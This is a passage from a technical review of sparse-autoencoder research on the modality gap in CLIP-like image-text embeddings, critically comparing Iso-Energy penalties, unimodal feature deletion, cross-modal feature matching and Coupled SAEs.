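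The recall losses have a similar problem. Five of the aligned dictionaries lose about two points of recall or less, but CLIP's loses 12.5, so its unimodal features must contribute something to matching photos with captions.

Part of CLIP's large improvement also comes from the weak starting point that Matching Pursuit gave it in the comparison of encoders. The plain TopK SAE from that comparison has a lower recall loss than the aligned SAE and a higher FDA (8.8). The aligned SAE does better on the bridge ratio, probing accuracy (0.92 against 0.88) and reconstruction. In the larger dictionaries, it leads on only one of the four measures, probing accuracy. BatchTopK matches its bridge ratio of 2.7 there, and the aligned SAE's FDA of 2.6 is the lowest of all the SAEs compared.

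So it is hard to tell how much of the benefit would remain with another encoder. Lee and colleagues later added the penalty to a TopK SAE and found little or no gain in retrieval.

The penalty also did not make the dictionaries more reproducible, although one motive for the Iso-Energy assumption was to steer training toward more stable solutions. For CLIP, the average distance between dictionaries from different random seeds rose from 0.15 for the plain SAE to 0.22 for the aligned one.

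### Many moderate features and a few strong offsets

In the aligned dictionaries, most features are bimodal and have moderate energy, but a few unimodal features have far more energy than the rest. These unimodal features are the near-copies of one constant direction per modality described in the earlier analysis. According to the paper, they account for much of the modality gap.

The feature directions fit this division. In a low-dimensional projection, the features form image-only, text-only and bimodal clusters. The image-only and text-only features point toward the embeddings of their own modality, while the bimodal features are roughly perpendicular to the difference between the modalities. The high probing accuracies measure this pattern, although the averages give the most weight to the strongest features and the offsets are easy to classify.

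This looks very different from the energy-weighted histograms of 2025, in which nearly all the energy was at the two ends. The difference can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because other things changed too, including the encoder, the training data, the number of active features and the use of squared activations. Squaring by itself gives more weight to features that fire rarely but strongly.

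Weaker unimodal features with recognizable content form a third group, between the offsets and the shared features. Dhimoïla and colleagues show image-only features for logos, electronic devices, sports, famous people and badly cropped pictures, and text-only features for news, traditional holidays and strings of names. They interpret these features as information specific to one modality. This is convincing for bad cropping, which captions rarely mention, but less so for sports, which they mention often. A feature for pictures of famous people and one for strings of names could even be the two halves of a bridge pair. One text-only feature, for ink cartridges and birthdays, also fires weakly for similar images.

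### Deleting the unimodal features

If unimodal features produce the gap, deleting them should close it. Deleting them means encoding an embedding, setting the activations of all unimodal features to zero, and rebuilding the embedding from the remaining features. In the zebra example with features for $s$, $g$ and $-g$, this removes the two gap features and leaves $0.91s$ for both the photo and the words.

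For CLIP on LAION, deleting the unimodal features reduced the distance between the image and text means from 0.723 to 0.040, but much of that drop follows arithmetically from the formula for the gap. The Wasserstein distance between the whole distributions is more informative. It fell from 0.679 to 0.355 for CLIP and by about a third on average over the six models, while subtracting each modality's mean lowered it by only about an eighth on average. A drop of a third is too small to support the paper's claim that unimodal features "fully explain" the gap. Some of the remaining distance is sampling noise, though, so we can't say how much of the gap is left.

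The researchers compared deletion with centring each modality and with the 2022 embedding shift, which here amounts to centring and then adding the midpoint between the two modality means to every embedding. The table gives recall on LAION, from 0 to 1, and all columns start from the SAE's reconstructions.

| Model | Unchanged | Unimodal features deleted | Centred | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
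| CLIP | 0.882 | 0.760 | 0.898 | 0.704 |
| CLIP-L | 0.909 | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.798 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.952 | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.913 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.966 | 0.935 |
| SigLIP | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.827 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.330 | 0.238 |

Deletion does better than the shift for every model, and the paper presents this comparison with CLIP-L as its example. But the shift is a weak baseline. Adding the same vector to every caption raises the score of captions that point along that vector, and the researchers found that even a random vector did less damage than the midpoint.

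Centring is the stronger baseline, with higher recall than deletion for all six models. It is also far simpler, since it needs two averages and no dictionary. For CLIP, deletion raises the share of failed matches from 12 to 24 percent, while centring lowers it to 10 percent.

On COCO, which the SAEs had not seen in training, deletion lowered recall by between 3 and 10 points for every model. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly for five of the six models. Centring again had a better average than deletion on both datasets. The paper's claim that deletion works "without harming performance" therefore holds for some models on some tasks, but not for CLIP.

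Deletion has one practical advantage, which is that it transfers. When the team centred COCO embeddings with the means from LAION, the two COCO means stayed about 0.43 apart on average. Deletion left them only 0.16 apart. (Anyone with a sample of COCO could of course compute its own means.)

Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge that all of these tests start from reconstructed embeddings, which is a serious limitation. Even with no features deleted, reconstruction lowers CLIP's recall from 0.97 to 0.88 on LAION and from 0.71 to 0.53 on COCO, and it lowers zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 60 to 35 percent. The dictionary evidently misses much of what CLIP uses to make fine distinctions, and nobody knows whether the missing part is shared or specific to one modality.

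One could avoid this by subtracting only the unimodal features' contribution from the original embedding, which would leave everything else in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error. The paper doesn't report that test.

### Distance to the tenth nearest image

To measure the mismatch that remains when the two means coincide, the team used a method for detecting unusual inputs. They computed the distance from each image and each caption to its tenth nearest image, then found the distance threshold that best separates captions from images. An accuracy of 50 percent would mean that captions lie among the images as if they were images, while 100 percent would mean that every caption is farther from its tenth nearest image than any image is from its own.

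The results for CLIP show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Treatment | Linear classifier | Tenth-neighbour test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Centre each modality | 50 percent | 99 percent |
| Delete the gap direction | 50 percent | 89 percent |
| Delete the coordinates that Schrodi and colleagues picked out | 100 percent | 98 percent |
| Delete the unimodal features | 50 percent | 63 percent |

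After centring, no flat boundary can separate images from captions, yet nearly every caption is still farther from the images than the images are from each other. This is the paper's best evidence about the gap. Centring would have completely removed a constant offset, so something else differs between the two sets. Most of that difference disappears when the unimodal features are removed. For example, photos with the same style or the same bad cropping are close to each other, and captions contain nothing that would bring them close in the same way.

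The evidence would be stronger with a control that deletes random features with the same total energy. Deleting features leaves fewer to tell embeddings apart, which could by itself bring captions closer to images. The control would measure this effect.

### When does deletion preserve a ranking?

Dhimoïla and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect that deletion is harmless. They write a query as $\omega+\gamma$, where $\omega$ is the part specific to its modality and $\gamma$ is the shared content. Its score for a candidate $y_i$ of length 1 is proportional to

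$$\omega\cdot y_i+\gamma\cdot y_i.$$

If $\omega\cdot y_i$ is the same for every candidate, removing $\omega$ changes all scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. This condition always holds if image-specific, text-specific and shared directions are all perpendicular to one another, because the image-specific part of a photo then has a dot product of zero with every caption.

The condition holds only approximately for real embeddings, so the paper adds a bound. Suppose $\omega\cdot y_i$ varies by at most 0.04 across the candidates. Two captions whose content scores differ by 0.10 then keep their order, but two whose content scores differ by 0.03 might swap. They swap exactly when the modality part is larger for the caption with the lower content score by more than 0.03.

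The proof removes $\omega$ only from the query, while the experiments remove the unimodal features from both the query and the candidates. Recall uses embeddings of length 1, so each caption then has to be rescaled by a different factor, which can change the order even if everything is perpendicular. For example, the order changes for a query whose shared content points along (1, 0) and two captions with shared parts (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0), each brought to length 1 by text-specific content.

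| | First caption | Second caption |
|---|---|---|
| Content score before deletion | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Length of the shared part | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Cosine after deletion and rescaling | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The first caption ranks higher before deletion, and the second ranks higher afterwards. CLIP's 12-point loss could therefore come from removing useful content in its unimodal features or from rescaling the captions. Scoring the stripped queries against the untouched captions would distinguish these two causes.

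### From ruby to sapphire

The decomposition can also help edit an image query with words. In the paper's illustration, someone has a picture of a ruby and wants to find a sapphire. The usual method adds the embedding of a phrase such as "is not red but blue" to the picture's embedding and searches for the nearest images. The restricted version adds only the phrase's bimodal features.

The restriction is there because the phrase's embedding contains the text offset as well as its meaning. Suppose every image contains 0.7 of a constant direction $u$, every text contains 0.7 of a perpendicular direction $v$, and the picture's content and the phrase's content are perpendicular to both and to each other. The sum of the picture and the phrase, rescaled to unit length, then contains 0.5 of each constant, so it fits with neither the images nor the texts. Without the phrase's offset, the rescaled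 sum contains 0.57 of $u$ and none of $v$, which is much more like an image.

The team tested this on FashionIQ, a dataset where each query combines a garment photo with a description of the desired change, and the task is to find the target photo. The tenth-neighbour test now measures how well queries can be separated from target photos, so 0.50 is ideal. The retrieval score is the average of recall within the first 10 results and recall within the first 50.

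| Model | Test score, usual sum | Test score, bimodal only | Retrieval, usual sum | Retrieval, bimodal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| CLIP-L | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.743 | 0.750 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.788 | 0.790 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.820 |
| SigLIP | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.787 | 0.798 |

The restricted queries are clearly closer to real images, but with scores of 0.61 to 0.77 they are not yet "in-distribution", although the paper calls them that. (Its appendix gives CLIP a score of 0.63 instead of 0.77 and does not explain the difference.) Retrieval improves for every model, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the usual sum's distance from any real image hardly matters for finding the right garment.

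The test score may be better partly because a phrase that has lost some of its features moves the query less far from the source photo, which alone would score about 0.50 since source and target photos have the same distribution. This can't be the full explanation, because the phrase still contributes its meaning: the restricted query reaches 0.683 in retrieval with CLIP, while the source photo alone reaches only 0.567. But subtracting the average text embedding from the phrase would also remove the offset, and without that comparison we don't know whether the dictionary was needed.

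### Shared features or bridge pairs?

Dhimoïla and colleagues find that shared features, not pairs of unimodal features, carry the information common to both modalities, and they present this as a correction of the 2025 study. But the two studies' claims are about different dictionaries. Bridge pairs must supply most of the cosine between a photo and its caption when a dictionary has few bimodal features, but bimodal features can supply it themselves when there are many. Finding that shared features carry most of the alignment in a dictionary trained to favor them therefore does not refute a finding from a dictionary trained without that pressure.

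The plain SAEs allow a fairer comparison, but the results are mixed. In four models, most of the bridge score already involved a bimodal feature, though the measure favors bimodal features. In CLIP, deleting the plain SAE's unimodal features lowered recall by 22 points, as we would expect if bridge pairs mattered. The team concedes that some unimodal features in plain SAEs carry information common to both modalities.

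The deletion experiment also tests retrieval only with bimodal features. The paper does not include the opposite experiment, which would delete the bimodal features and measure retrieval with the unimodal ones. Guessing among 256 candidates gives a recall of 0.004. If the unimodal features of the aligned SAE scored near that, they would hold no usable common information. A score of 0.3 would mean that bridge pairs were still contributing to retrieval.

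The aligned SAE can show whether the embeddings permit a more shared dictionary without a loss of accuracy. With the penalty, pairs of unimodal features made up 40 percent of SigLIP2's bridge score instead of 58 percent, and the reconstruction error stayed at 0.115. The same embeddings therefore allow an equally accurate dictionary that relies less on such pairs, so the larger share was a product of the training method.

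For CLIP, the error rose by 16 percent. This penalty doesn't shrink activations, so shrinkage can't explain the increase, though it might for the group-sparse loss. We would expect an increase if some concepts have somewhat different directions in CLIP's image and text embeddings, because a single shared feature would then fit neither exactly. The paper doesn't report how much the error varies across repeated runs, so the increase could also be chance variation in training.

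## June 2026: the same concept in different directions

The group-sparse loss and the Iso-Energy penalty are both designed to make one feature, with one direction, represent a concept in both photos and captions. This works well only if the concept has nearly the same direction in both. Lee and colleagues tested that assumption in a workshop paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They found that matching image and text features often point in clearly different directions, which they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. If they are right, the split between image and text features reflects a difference in the embeddings, and a loss that removes the split may have to merge two different directions into one.

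### Measuring the angle between matched features

Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on COCO's image embeddings and another on its caption embeddings. Each SAE had 8,192 features, with eight active per embedding. Because the SAEs are separate, each can use all its features to fit its own modality.

The two dictionaries list their features in unrelated orders, so the team next worked out which ones correspond. They put photos and their matching captions through the two SAEs and correlated the activations of every image feature with those of every text feature. A high correlation suggests that two features stand for the same concept. They then measured the cosine distance between the two features' directions (1 minus their cosine), which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

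In CLIP, for example, one image feature and one text feature both respond to baseball. Their activations have a correlation of 0.67, but the distance between their directions is 0.42, or about 55 degrees. For a pair of features about policemen, the distance is 0.50, or 60 degrees. Pairs with higher correlations tend to be closer, but even when the correlation is 0.8 or more, the distances do not cluster around zero. The same pattern appeared in CLIP, MetaCLIP (a version of CLIP from Meta), OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, and in larger versions of all four.

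The two baseball features still have a lot in common. Their cosine is 0.58, while unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. We can write each direction as the same shared part of length 0.76 plus its own private part of length 0.65, with all three parts perpendicular to each other.

It is less certain how much of the private part comes from CLIP, because SAEs do not recover directions exactly. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained SAEs on the same embeddings with different seeds, the distances were about 0.08 for common features and much larger for rare ones. Lee and colleagues do not report an obvious control, which would be to train two image SAEs with different seeds, match their features by correlation, and measure the distances between the matched features.

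The baseball features may also differ somewhat in meaning. If each fired at a constant strength on 1 percent of the pairs, a correlation of 0.67 would mean that for about a third of the photos that activate the image feature, the caption does not activate the text feature. An SAE limited to eight features per photo will tend to bundle things that occur together, such as a batter, a glove and a lawn. The image direction then tilts toward lawns, but the text direction does not, because captions about baseball seldom mention the grass. In that case the two dictionaries would really differ, but CLIP could still have a single direction for baseball itself.

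### Why reconstruction favours two features per concept

To explain how different directions lead to a split, Lee and colleagues use a simple model of the embeddings. Concept $i$ has a direction $\phi_i$ in images and a direction $\psi_i$ in text, both of length 1, and a matching image and text contain the same concepts with the same strengths $z_i$:

$$x=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i.$$

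They then assume that concepts are so rare that an embedding hardly ever contains more than one, and that the SAE has one active feature per embedding. With $n$ concepts and at least $2n$ features, the SAE can give each of the $2n$ directions its own feature and reconstruct nearly everything exactly. It cannot do this with one feature per concept, because a single feature only produces multiples of its own direction. Training for reconstruction therefore favours a split dictionary. The split arises here because photos and words have different directions for the same concept, whereas in the earlier zebra example it arose even though they shared one.

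If there are fewer than $2n$ features, some directions have to share one. Lee and colleagues prove which grouping is best. Merging two equally strong directions with a cosine of $\rho$ adds $1-\rho$ to their combined squared error, so merging the closest directions adds the least error, whatever they mean. Suppose the zebra direction in photos has a cosine of 0.5 with the zebra direction in text, and 0.7 with the horse direction in photos. Merging the two zebra directions adds an error of 0.5, while merging zebras with horses in photos adds only 0.3. A smaller dictionary may therefore stop distinguishing zebras from horses in photos before it uses one feature for zebras in both photos and text.

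They also tested the model on synthetic embeddings with 1,024 shared concepts, 512 image-only concepts and 512 text-only concepts. Counting an image direction and a text direction for each shared concept, this makes 3,072 directions. The shared SAE had 8,192 features, yet it often merged the two directions of a concept when they were close but not identical. Two separate SAEs with 4,096 features each avoided this and recovered the directions more accurately. So training may not find the split solution even when the dictionary has enough room for it. When the image and text directions were identical, the shared SAE did better than the separate ones.

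### What merging costs

If the image and text directions of a single concept of strength 1 have a cosine of 0.5, roughly the value Lee and colleagues measured, they are 60 degrees apart. The best shared feature lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, and reproduces cos² 30° = 0.75 of each embedding's squared length, so merging loses a quarter of the signal in both modalities.

A penalty that rewards sharing can make this loss worthwhile. Lee and colleagues' version of the Iso-Energy penalty subtracts the dot product of the two codes, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the training loss. With two separate features, the error and the dot product are both zero, so the total is zero. With one merged feature, the errors add up to 0.5 and the dot product is 0.75, so the total is $0.5-0.75\lambda$. The merged feature is better when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.67, because this total is then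 below zero. The group-sparse loss has a similar threshold of 0.65. Because it also penalizes activation itself, it has a second threshold at 1.22, above which the best solution is to switch both features off.

| Cosine of the two directions | Squared error after merging, each modality | Iso-Energy weight that forces merging | Group-sparse weight that forces merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
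| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.58 (baseball) | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

This trade-off between reconstruction and sharing depends on allowing only one active feature per embedding. If two can be active, the SAE can use the halfway direction as a shared feature and add one private feature for each modality.

| Dictionary, at a cosine of 0.5 | Active features per embedding | Squared error | Dot product of the codes |
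|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate features | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One merged feature | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One shared feature and two private ones | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |

The third dictionary reconstructs perfectly and shares as much as the merged one. Kaushik and colleagues used the same idea in their theorem, where they rewrote a text feature as a part along an image feature plus a remainder. Sharing and accuracy are therefore compatible even when the directions differ, but achieving both takes more active features. If only 32 features can be active and every concept uses two, the dictionary can represent only 16 concepts at once.

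The published penalty weights are also well below these thresholds. Kaushik and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 for the group-sparse loss. The thresholds for this loss shrink in proportion to a concept's strength. In an embedding made up of 32 equally strong, perpendicular concepts, each has a strength of 0.18. At that strength, a weight of 0.05 forces a merger only when the cosine is above about 0.82.

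Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001 for the Iso-Energy penalty. This corresponds to 0.05 here if their implementation averages the squared error over CLIP's 512 dimensions, as it probably does. Their penalty uses the cosine of the codes instead of the dot product, which changes the threshold weight to $1-\rho$, or half that if the implementation also averages over the two modalities. The model then predicts mergers only when the cosine $\rho$ is above about 0.90 to 0.95. At the published weights, neither loss should merge the two baseball features, although training could still settle on a suboptimal merged solution.

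### Matching the features afterwards

Lee and colleagues propose matching the features after training. They train a separate SAE for each modality and calculate the correlations between image and text features as before. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, and they renumber the text features to fit it. If image feature 1789 and text feature 1654 both respond to baseball, the text feature gets the number 1789. Renumbering does not change the directions or activations, so the reconstructions stay exactly the same.

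A matched pair is much like a bridge pair, except that the matching ignores direction and gives each feature just one partner. The matching also assigns partners to features that should have none. For example, it pairs an image feature for bad cropping with some text feature, however low their correlation.

For the main comparison, the team trained SAEs on 2.8 million captioned web images from CC3M, using CLIP ViT-B/32 and 32 active features. The shared dictionaries had 8,192 features and the separate ones had 4,096 each, so all methods had the same number of parameters. The retrieval columns give the percentage of COCO queries for which the correct match's code ranked first. All figures are averages of three runs.

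| Method | Squared error on COCO | Image to text | Text to image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared SAE, Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared SAE, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Matching scores more than twice as high as the best competing method on retrieval in both directions. On ImageNet, it scores slightly below the group-sparse loss. Without matching, the separate SAEs perform at chance, as we would expect when the same feature number stands for unrelated things in the two codes.

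Lee and colleagues both trained separate dictionaries and matched features after training, so the result does not show that separate dictionaries are needed. They could also have matched the image and text features of the shared SAE after training. If that dictionary is split, it contains bridge pairs too, and renumbering its text features might improve retrieval just as much. This control would take minutes to run on the existing dictionaries.

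The squared errors give little evidence that sharing a dictionary reduces accuracy. The shared SAE's error is only 0.001 higher than the separate SAEs', and adding the Iso-Energy penalty raises it by another 0.001. Only the group-sparse loss clearly increases the error, by 0.015. As we saw earlier, its effect on the activations alone could add 0.01 to 0.02 at the published weight, so the increase need not come from merged directions.

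Lee and colleagues also used the matched features to steer images toward each of COCO's 80 object categories. For each category, they found the text feature whose activation differed most between captions that do and don't mention the object. They then added the direction of the matched image feature to the embeddings of 100 photos without the object. Searches using the changed embeddings ranked photos of the object higher with matched features than with any of the other methods. This test is more demanding than comparing codes, because a concept selected using text alone must have the right effect on images.

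### Larger models and CLIP's own accuracy

The advantage of matching is much smaller for some other models. Each cell in the next table gives image-to-text retrieval first and ImageNet accuracy second.

| Method | CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 18.2, 38.9 | 8.9, 18.7 | 26.5, 50.9 |
| Iso-Energy penalty | 16.8, 39.4 | 9.2, 18.9 | 27.1, 50.3 |
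| Group-sparse loss | 14.2, 45.0 | 10.1, 34.3 | 23.7, 53.9 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 22.6, 35.9 | 21.0, 29.2 | 27.4, 42.4 |

Matching has the highest retrieval score for every model, but for the large OpenCLIP its lead is 0.3 points, far smaller than the 2.2-point variation between runs. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that deleting a plain SAE's unimodal features hardly affected retrieval for this model. Its ordinary dictionaries evidently have enough shared features already, which leaves less for matching to improve.

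On ImageNet, matching does worse than even the plain shared SAE for both large models. This may be because many of the thousand classes are rare in CC3M, so the correlations that determine the matching are unreliable for them.

The results also depend on the number of active features. On image-to-text retrieval with CLIP ViT-B/32, matching scores 13.3 with 16 active features, compared with 5.1 for the group-sparse loss. With 64 active features, matching drops to 11.2 and the group-sparse loss rises to 11.8.

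Lee and colleagues' tables omit the original embeddings, so they do not show how much accuracy each method loses. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured 60 percent on ImageNet with the embeddings of the same CLIP ViT-B/32, while the best codes in the main comparison reach 26.6 percent. OpenAI's best CLIP model scored 76.2 percent, and no code for CLIP ViT-L/14 exceeds 45.0 percent. Using sparse codes instead of embeddings therefore affects accuracy more than the choice between matching and sharing does.

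### Why the Iso-Energy penalty did so little

The Iso-Energy penalty improved all four measures of sharing in all six models in the original study, but it made almost no difference in Lee and colleagues' comparison. CLIP's score fell from 6.1 to 4.7, which is within the variation between runs, and with 16 active features it rose from 3.0 to 4.2.

The most likely reason is that the penalty was too weak. Lee and colleagues do not state its weight for the real embeddings. The published value may have no effect in code that sums the squared error over the dimensions instead of averaging it. In that case, we would expect the errors to barely change from those of the plain SAE.

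Lee and colleagues also used a different encoder, TopK, with BatchTopK in one other test, so the penalty did not start from the weak CLIP dictionary that Matching Pursuit had produced. They trained on CC3M instead of LAION and allowed 32 active features instead of 20.

The two studies also measure different things. The original tested retrieval with embeddings rebuilt from the shared features, whereas Lee and colleagues compared whole sparse codes. A penalty could make the shared features sufficient for retrieval but leave strong unimodal features in the codes, which would lower their cosine similarity. Running the newer test on the Matching Pursuit version, with the penalty weight retuned, would show which of these differences matters.

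### Does a modality gap prove that directions differ?

Lee and colleagues' proof that a modality gap implies heterogeneity depends on an assumption whose weakness we have already seen, that a photo and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. It also defines a gap unusually broadly, as an average cosine below 1 between matching images and texts. Image and text embeddings could be completely mixed and have the same mean, and they would still have a gap by this definition if matching pairs had a cosine of 0.95.

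The assumption of equal content also fails for ordinary concepts, not just for a constant offset like the one in the earlier example. Suppose a photo shows a zebra behind a fence and the caption mentions only the zebra. If the zebra direction $s$ and the fence direction $f$ are perpendicular and equally strong, the photo's embedding is $(s+f)/\sqrt2$ and the caption's is $s$. Although "zebra" has the same direction in both, their cosine is 0.71 because the caption leaves out the fence. Schrodi and colleagues' account of the gap would lead us to expect such omissions.

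The model cannot represent this omission, because every concept in it has a direction of length 1 in both modalities. Lee and colleagues do include image-only concepts in their synthetic data, by setting the text directions of those concepts to zero. But if we allow that in the proof, a fence that appears only in photos counts as heterogeneous by definition, and we can conclude nothing from the proposition about the concepts that photos and captions share.

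The case for differing directions therefore depends on the measured angles. Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions may differ because contrastive training aligns frequent concepts more strongly than rare ones, since frequent concepts contribute more to the similarity of matching pairs. One could check this by plotting the distance between matched features against their energy. But SAEs also recover rare features least reliably, so the plot would need the same two-seed control.

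### Translating an embedding and agreeing on its code

Renumbering features makes the codes of a photo and its caption more similar, but each code still needs its own dictionary to turn it back into an embedding. Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, examine what such pairs of dictionaries can achieve. The paper appeared in June 2026 and has the same lead author as the Iso-Energy study. It distinguishes two kinds of alignment. With $E$ for an encoder, $D$ for a decoder, and the subscripts I and T for image and text, they are

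$$\text{translation: } D_T(E_I(x))=y,\qquad \text{concept consistency: } E_I(x)=E_T(y).$$

Translation means we can encode a photo, decode the result with the text dictionary, and get the caption's embedding. Concept consistency means the photo and the caption have the same code. If the codes are the same and each SAE reconstructs its own modality perfectly, translation follows, because decoding the photo's code with the text dictionary is the same as decoding the caption's.

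The reverse is not always true. Suppose the image encoder uses feature 7 for zebras, the text encoder uses feature 12, and the text dictionary contains the zebra direction under both numbers. The text dictionary then decodes the photo's code to the right caption embedding, even though the photo's code and the caption's code share no active features.

Under these definitions, if images and text share a decoder and bias, identical codes decode to the same embedding. A photo and a caption whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.30 are 1.18 apart, so no shared dictionary can give them identical codes and also reconstruct both accurately. Separate dictionaries can do both, even if every concept has one direction for images and another for text.

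Both kinds of alignment have a weaker version that concerns only distributions. The image codes can have the same distribution as the text codes even if no photo's code matches its caption's code. The original Iso-Energy assumption is of this weaker kind because it compares only average squared activations.

### The Coupled SAE

Dhimoila and colleagues put these goals into a method they call the Coupled SAE. It trains two BatchTopK SAEs together and adds as many as four terms to the reconstruction loss. Two of the terms apply translation and consistency to matching pairs, and the other two apply them to distributions, which requires no pairs. For the codes, the distribution terms compare how each active feature's activations are distributed over images and over text.

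The main experiments connect different image models, but an appendix reports results for image and text embeddings. The extraction score measures how well each SAE preserves the information in its own modality. The translation score measures how well that information is preserved after decoding with the other modality's dictionary, and the consistency score tests the codes directly. All three include ImageNet accuracy and CLIP's contrastive loss.

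| Terms added to reconstruction | Extraction | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Translation, all pairs | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Consistency, all pairs | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Both, all pairs | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Both, distributions only | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both, distributions plus 1 pair in 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

These experiments used CLIP and the large OpenCLIP, but the paper does not specify which model the scores are for. It also names COCO as the dataset in one place and LAION in another.

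Training for translation gives a good part of the consistency that direct training achieves, but training for consistency gives no translation, so neither replaces the other. For images and text, training for translation lowers extraction from 0.90 to 0.74. Between image models it lowered extraction only from 0.91 to 0.90, and training for consistency lowered it more. The drop is probably larger for images and text because two image models can both capture a photo almost completely, while a caption's embedding lacks much of what the photo shows. Those missing details are then less useful to an encoder that has to predict captions.

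Surprisingly, the last row shows that the Coupled SAE did much better with pairing information for only 0.1 percent of the data, about 1,000 pairs out of a million, than with all the pairs. Matching distributions alone achieved nothing, because a photo feature for zebras can just as easily line up with a text feature for buses if both are equally common. A few known pairs apparently rule out most of the wrong combinations.

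The rows with all pairs lack the distribution terms, and those terms may account for the whole improvement, so we cannot conclude that fewer pairs are better. For image models, Dhimoila and colleagues tried further combinations and found that the number of pairs made little difference once all the terms were present.

The experiment also makes the task easier than it would be for someone with few image-text pairs. The unpaired images and texts are ordinary pairs in shuffled order, so both sets cover the same subjects in the same proportions. CLIP had also learned from 400 million pairs before anyone trained an SAE on its embeddings. Another test avoids this second problem by connecting DINOv2, an image model, to a separately trained text model. The connected models matched the ImageNet accuracy that earlier researchers had reported for a conventional learned connection between such models.

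The paper also tested crosscoders, which sum the outputs of several encoders into one common code. Their consistency score between image models was 0.79 with the common code but fell to zero when each encoder produced its own code. This supports the earlier doubt about the overlap Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues measured under joint selection.

### Work since June

No one seems to have replied directly to Lee and colleagues by early December 2026, but two later papers address related problems in other kinds of models. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, July 2026) studies Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that processes image patches and words together. It reports that the features of a single SAE trained on both were much less coherent for images than for text. For instance, a feature for park benches might also fire on the surrounding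 grass.

Their remedy groups image patches into regions, using the model's attention and the patches' positions. It then adds penalties that encourage a feature to cover a whole region and different regions to use different features. In layer 15, the overlap between features and meaningful regions rose from 0.52 to 0.59. The share of features with the same explanation for images and text also rose, by 4.3 percent in layer 5, even though the penalties applied only to the images.

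This is indirect evidence for the bundling explanation of the baseball angle. If cleaner image features agree better with text, some of the mismatch between modalities comes from badly separated image features. But the gain is small, and Liao and colleagues worked with individual patches, whereas CLIP represents the whole photo with one embedding. Nobody has measured whether the angle between matched CLIP features shrinks when the image features are cleaner.

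In November, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) connected DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna in *SAVERA*, using one sparse encoder with separate decoders. They note that a shared feature does not necessarily mean the same thing in both models, so their training includes a term that raises the correlation between a feature's activations on images and on the matching captions. Lee and colleagues maximize the same correlation after training, by renumbering features. DINOv2 and Vicuna never had a common space, so the method's success cannot show whether CLIP stores a concept in one direction or two.
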